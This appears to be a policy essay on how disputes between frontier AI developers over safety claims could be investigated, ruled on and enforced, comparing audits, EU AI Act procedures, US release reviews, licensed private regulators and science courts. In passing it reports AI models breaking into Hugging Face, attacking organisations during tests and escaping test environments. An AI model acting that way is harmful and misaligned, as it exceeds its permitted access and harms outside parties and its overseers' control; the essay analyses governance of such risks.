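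| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Check claims about particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice, and their suggested minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
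| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's assessment seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. METR saw a great deal of private information, but it took the scores of unreleased models from Anthropic's records. Nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified them. In a bitter dispute between rivals, though, the loser would probably ask how the panel knew that the winner hadn't left something out, and only a level 4 audit could fully answer that question.

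Brundage and colleagues also want strict rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and companies would have to use standard contract terms, so that they couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor in either direction. ICANN's rule for its technical panel has no such waiting period. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company.

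The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) leaves developers with much more control. It describes outsiders confirming a developer's work, testing its claims with their own methods, or supplying expertise it lacks. Developers choose when and how deeply outsiders assess their work, based on what they expect to be most useful, and the assessments don't replace internal safety processes. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge. Their approach is better for settling a dispute, because a developer that controls the timing and depth of an assessment can avoid most unfavorable findings.

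The Forum explains why tests are hard to repeat in practice. The assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which may reveal company secrets. Even then, the model can give different answers each time. Assessors therefore tend to repeat a test only when the result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A panel with a few weeks to report would be wise to do the same.

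### Why members can't all see the file

A multistakeholder body that gave every member the same evidence would show Anthropic's training data to OpenAI. Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping information private: it may be commercially sensitive, or it may be useful to malicious actors. These call for different precautions. A company can safely show a commercial secret to a trustworthy person who doesn't work for a competitor, and the secret loses value as rivals catch up. Instructions for how to make a virus are dangerous for years, so as few people as possible should see them, regardless of employer.

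Competition law adds another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses how American antitrust law might apply when frontier developers work together on safety. Its concerns include sharing competitively sensitive information and agreeing to restrict output. A panel could raise both, because it would handle rivals' secrets, and if it ruled that a model was too dangerous to release, some of the body's members would profit from the delay. The model's developer might then sue, as VeriSign sued ICANN under competition law over a search page, and would have far more money at stake.

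Such a lawsuit might fail, as VeriSign's competition claim did, but Felstead argues that the possibility of being sued may alone deter developers from cooperating. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead suggests official guidance or new legislation to protect certain kinds of collaboration. Without either, developers' lawyers would have good reason to advise them against taking part in a panel run by their competitors.

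Civil society groups have a more basic problem with keeping the evidence safe. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its own systems. In March, thieves stole a key for accessing public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

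METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can afford to protect developers' confidential evidence. A union body with ETUC's small budget for standards work would be an easy target for anyone who wanted to steal a frontier developer's secrets.

### Cleared experts, neutral sites and public summaries

The most promising remedy is to let a few people see the evidence on behalf of everyone else. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A multistakeholder body could appoint a technical panel of perhaps five experts on the same terms. Unions and campaign groups could help choose the panel without storing any files. Developers seem willing to trust the same outside organization, since METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,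 Meta and Amazon.

Like METR's readers, the other members would then be relying on a conclusion they couldn't check. This is tolerable if the panel answers a narrow factual question and the full membership then debates the threshold in public. It would be much harder to defend if the same five people also set the threshold in private.

The parties need a fair chance to answer the evidence. If OpenAI challenged a claim about Anthropic's model and lost, it would want to know why, and the reason might be in Anthropic's files. Courts in trade-secret cases sometimes let each side's outside lawyers and experts see documents that their clients can't. A panel could do the same, but there are few independent AI experts, and one who had studied Anthropic's training methods might find it hard to advise OpenAI on anything else for a while.

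A neutral testing site could reduce how much each side has to reveal in disputes about what a model can do. The developer would bring a copy of the model, the evaluator would bring its private questions, and neither would leave with the other's material. The site could also keep the copy unchanged in case someone appealed. But it would have been of little use for METR's main question, because testing a model can't show how many researchers Anthropic had hired. The site would also need very good security, both to keep intruders out and to stop agents under test from attacking outsiders, as they did in AISI's July incident.

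Public summaries are the easiest remedy to adopt, but also the easiest to abuse. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where they are taking its word. Some evaluators have had weaker rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it redacted nothing.

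A panel should go further than METR could by deciding itself which redactions to accept, after hearing the developer's reasons. It could also set a date for releasing commercial secrets, because details that would help a competitor today may no longer help in two years. Sometimes a summary can be useful while disclosing very little. From the figure of 1.97, readers can judge whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair description without learning anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

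## Who could rule on a dispute and enforce the ruling

Suppose developer A announces that its rival, B, has released a model that crosses B's own safety threshold for hacking, without the safeguards B's policy requires. B denies it and says A ran the tests badly. A panel with access to all of B's files might work out who was right, but B could ignore its finding unless somebody had the power to make B comply. Somebody also has to decide how much hacking ability is too much. Governments, private regulators and expert panels would each divide this work differently.

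### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but a rival developer would find it hard to start a case. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts formal complaints only from companies that have built a product on the model in question, which a rival usually hasn't done.

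PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes two alternatives. One is a general complaints tool, which excludes breaches of the rules for model providers. The other lets people with a professional connection to a provider, such as B's own safety staff, report that provider anonymously. One of B's customers could use the formal channel, but it would have to give its name, and B could read the complaint while defending itself.

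A could also send its evidence to the Commission's AI Office informally, or try to persuade the 60 independent experts on the Act's Scientific Panel. Under *Article 90*, the panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". This needs a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert doesn't oblige the AI Office to do anything.

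If the AI Office did act, *Article 92* would let it evaluate B's model after consulting a board of member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code and any access B's own employees have. It can also make B switch off logging so B can't see what the testers are asking. METR could only request information from Anthropic, which was free to decline.

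The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they have had with B or another developer over at least the previous 12 months, whereas ICANN's rule for its technical panel covers only current conflicts. B can object to an expert.

Before the Commission fines B, it has to send B its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. B's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file but can't show it to B. If one of them takes a job with B or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they have to tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. A panel judging two rivals would need rules much like these.

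Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask B to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or recall it. It can fine B up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and B can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for models on sale before August 2025.

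Even if A showed that B's model had crossed B's own threshold, it would still not have shown that B broke the Act. The Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks doesn't set a limit on how good at hacking a model may be, so B's model could lawfully cross the threshold if B's safeguards were good enough. The Commission would have to decide whether they were. It would therefore investigate the facts, decide how much risk was acceptable and impose any penalty.

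The Commission's first cases show how long this can take. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

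The companies may also have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Stanciuc's account includes the counterargument that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the Commission loses this argument, it may be unable to act on a complaint about a model that B uses only internally.

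### Release reviews in the United States

The US government has acted faster but explained much less. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported in July 2026 that officials were also deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

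An executive order from June asks developers to show the government powerful models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing these models in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has been allowed to read it.

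Developer A could take its evidence to officials and ask them to delay developer B's next release. They might agree within days, which is an advantage if A is right. But B might not know what standard it had failed to meet, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence or A's lobbying had persuaded the officials. The problem would be worse if B were a small developer of open models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out.

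The government could check A's claim using its own testers at a centre in the Commerce Department. But PBS News reported in November that the testers also have to answer informally to the White House, which would give their findings less weight.

### Licensed private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wants private organisations to do most of this work. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes a government commission that would license several of them after checking their expertise and independence from industry. Each would publish its own safety standards and annually audit the developers it certified. Developers could choose whether to join and which organisation would regulate them.

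In return, a certified developer would be protected from most lawsuits over what its users do with its models. If a criminal used B's model to hack a hospital, the hospital couldn't sue B for negligence unless B had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover harm from B's own use of the model, such as the model escaping during testing.

Ball argues that competing regulators would find cheaper and better ways to oversee AI than a single agency would, and that they could specialise, for instance in open models. He draws on "regulatory markets", an idea Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark. Clark sat on the OECD's expert group while at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

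Ball's proposal doesn't include a way for developer A to challenge developer B's certificate. A could complain to B's regulator, which might retest the model and find that it met that regulator's standards. A's own regulator might reach the opposite conclusion under different standards, and neither conclusion would bind the other regulator. The government commission could investigate, but its main sanction is to revoke a regulator's licence, so it would have to ask whether the regulator had been negligent rather than whether B's model is dangerous.

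Even if B's regulator withdrew the certificate, B could keep selling the model. The legal protection might not be worth enough to change its mind. If B faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment over misuse, full protection is worth about $100 million a year. B would lose that much in two weeks if withholding the model cost it $50 million a week. This calculation leaves out B's reputation and the help that a regulator's finding would give anyone who later sued. B might still choose to comply for those reasons.

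California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, a bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers, who would then have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill defined these organizations by their function, not their membership, so the label again revealed little about who would make the decisions. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. It instead enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but creates no private regulators.

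Ball proposes collective punishment to deter developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. If a lax regulator certified developers A and B, and B's model then caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the regulator's licence and A would lose its protection too. A therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator with a bad reputation.

Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, and it would become harder to use as a regulator grew. If one organisation certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all its clients to lawsuits at once, including the careful ones. Officials would be reluctant to do that, and developers would know it. The penalty would also come only after serious misconduct, whereas A's complaint is meant to prevent harm.

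*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's August 2026 blueprint for federal law, offers a better answer. It uses a newer name for such bodies, independent verification organisations, and would give developers no legal protection for passing their checks. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Once there were enough good verifiers, each developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. B could still pick a lenient verifier, but would gain much less from it if a stricter one was testing the same model.

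### The science court

In a 1967 article in *Science*, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran a large research laboratory, proposed an institution that would rule on the scientific part of a public controversy and leave the moral and political parts to elected officials. People who argued a case would not judge it, and the judges would publish their conclusions. The idea became known as the science court.

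In 1976, a US government task force under Kantrowitz worked out a procedure in which each side would appoint a scientist to argue its case and list the factual claims it relied on. The other side would accept or challenge each claim. Judges from neighbouring scientific fields, with no stake in the outcome, would hear cross-examination on the challenged claims. They would then report what was known and how uncertain it was, without recommending a policy.

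This procedure would suit parts of A's complaint well. A might claim that B's model broke into a test network in 12% of attempts, that A had used only tools available to criminals, and that the model was too dangerous to sell. B might accept the first claim and challenge the second, and the judges would refuse to hear the third. Everyone would at least know what the two companies disagreed about, which is often unclear when they argue through blog posts.

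The United States never set up the court. It came closest in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court to examine the health risks of a high-voltage power line that farmers were fighting. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the region needed the line, and the two sides never agreed on terms. A ruling on health effects alone would not have addressed the farmers' complaint that they had to bear the burden of supplying electricity to other people.

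The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued at the time that most such controversies were really about values and power, so a ruling on the facts wouldn't end them and might even disguise a political choice as a scientific one. Other critics feared that scientists trained to win an argument would hide weaknesses in their own evidence. Choosing which questions the court considers is also political. If the judges could consider only whether B's model helped professional hackers, A might lose even if the model made amateurs much more dangerous.

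In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg pointed out another difficulty, which is that some factual questions are impractical to answer. He estimated that it would take eight billion mice to test whether a very low dose of radiation raised their mutation rate by half a percent. Similarly, to be 95% confident that an AI model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. That may be feasible for short conversations, but not for day-long hacking exercises.

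Kantrowitz's supporters could reply that judges can report uncertainty as well as answers, and that narrowing a dispute is useful even if that doesn't settle it. This seems right for A and B, which would probably agree that a model shouldn't help criminals attack hospitals, but the Minnesota farmers and the power company agreed on much less.

### Panels that review the evidence in general

Governments have had more success setting up panels that don't issue rulings. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 experts summarise research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The report doesn't recommend policies. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence in annual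 reports.

Neither would take A's complaint, but they could help whoever did by establishing which tests of hacking ability predict real attacks. An annual report could also provide some of the common ground that existing standards gave ICANN's technical panel, though it might be out of date by the time a new model appeared.

Assessing a whole field is also politically easier than judging one company. When researchers disagree, a report can describe both views, but a judge who did only that in A's case would leave B free to carry on.

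The EU's Scientific Panel falls between the two because it can raise an alert about a particular model. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that escape human control and how well people can monitor them. Its members include Bengio, who helped write the EU's code of practice, Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for graded audits, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research. They are well qualified, but B could point out that Apollo tests models for B's competitors. As at ICANN, a rule against all past ties might leave too few qualified people.

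### The 2026 legislative proposals

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI complained in the summer that no existing law, and no proposal at the time, required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI was about to publish a competing plan, so it had a reason to be harsh. If ARI is right, an official applying those proposals could find that B had broken its own safety policy but would have no basis for ruling that the policy was too weak.

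In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Outside evaluators would therefore supply much of the evidence on A's claim, while the government would presumably make the final decision on whether B could train its next model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

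Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would leave time for a proper investigation, since ICANN's panel had 45 days and METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. But the wait would apply to using the model for AI research, so it wouldn't necessarily stop B from selling it to the public.

ARI's blueprint is the clearest about who would decide. It would apply to developers that had used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies. Private verifiers might later share the work, but the government would settle differences between them and make the final ruling.

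ARI would let the government ask a private verifier whether B followed its published framework, which is a technical question, but would never delegate the judgment of whether the framework is strict enough. This division resembles Kantrowitz's separation of science from policy, but the examiners would compare B with a written standard, so they would have less room to apply their own views about acceptable risk.

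When someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants the developer to halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved, so a complaint from A could stop B's work. Delay helped VeriSign in the Site Finder dispute, but under ARI's rule it would hurt B and might help A. A would therefore have an incentive to dispute B's safeguards whenever B was about to launch a better product. The rule would work better if only an examiner's finding, not a competitor's accusation, could trigger the halt.

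The government could also issue an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and B could appeal. This gives B much more protection than the current US system. However, the judge would probably know little about hacking tests and would have to choose quickly between the government's experts and B's.

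### The case for dividing the work

Dividing the roles would let experts establish the facts, give the people affected a say in the threshold and leave enforcement to a public authority. The EU already has many of the parts. Its Scientific Panel consists of experts, its Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society, and the Commission can fine developers. But the panel and the forum only advise, and the Commission can overrule both.

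A stronger version might settle the threshold first, before A or B has anything to gain from a particular answer. A multistakeholder body could propose that a model needs extra safeguards if it breaks into a standard copy of a hospital's network in more than 10% of attempts, within a fixed computing budget. Hospital staff would know how quickly they can repair the damage, and developers would know what the safeguards cost. The public authority would then adopt the threshold, or change it and explain why.

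If A complained, five experts with no current ties to either company would test B's model. Suppose the model succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts, or 12%. If the attempts are independent, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.5% to 16.5%, so the model could be over or under the threshold.

B loses if it has to show that its model is below 10%, but wins if A has to show that the model is above 10%. The experts can't choose between these rules on scientific grounds, so the multistakeholder body has to choose one when it sets the threshold. The experts could also run 2,000 attempts. If the success rate were still 12%, the interval would narrow to between 10.6% and 13.4%, and B would lose under either rule.

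The main advantage of this design is that each group does what it is relatively good at. Nobody votes on how often the model succeeded, and the experts don't decide how much danger hospital patients should accept. The authority can make B comply, as ICANN's contracts made VeriSign comply. The design would also make it easier to find out what went wrong after a bad decision. If later tests showed that the true success rate was 3%, the mistake would be the experts', whereas if their rate was right but hospitals were still harmed, the threshold would probably be wrong.

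Nelkin's objection is still partly right, because a threshold can cover only dangers that somebody has anticipated. If the members had written their rule about hospital networks, it would have been little use against a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at tricking staff into revealing passwords. The experts would then have to stretch the existing threshold or send the question back to the members. Sending it back is more honest but slower, and the authority would need the power to act until the members decided.

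Governments might also disagree. The Commission could withdraw B's model from the European market while American officials allowed it, or the reverse. B could still sell to most of the world, and a model that anyone can download is very hard to recall from any market. A shared panel of experts could prevent disputes about the facts, as Mutual Acceptance of Data does for chemicals, but each government would still decide how to act on them. A government that wanted to protect its own developer could accept the panel's figure of 12% and choose a higher threshold.

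The most serious objection is that a good regulator could do all of this without a multistakeholder body. Drug regulators employ scientists, take advice, decide what risks are acceptable and enforce those decisions, which courts can review. ARI's blueprint works in much the same way. Its standards would draw on developers' practices, government analysis and independent research, with no formal seats for unions or civil society. A single agency is simpler and more clearly accountable.

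A single agency is also easier for one president or one industry to control. If officials had to publish the experts' findings and respond to the stakeholders' proposed threshold, they could still overrule both, but they would have to do so publicly. This benefit is modest and depends on unions and civil society groups having enough money and technical help to make a proposal worth answering. ETUC would struggle to do that for frontier AI on its small standards budget.
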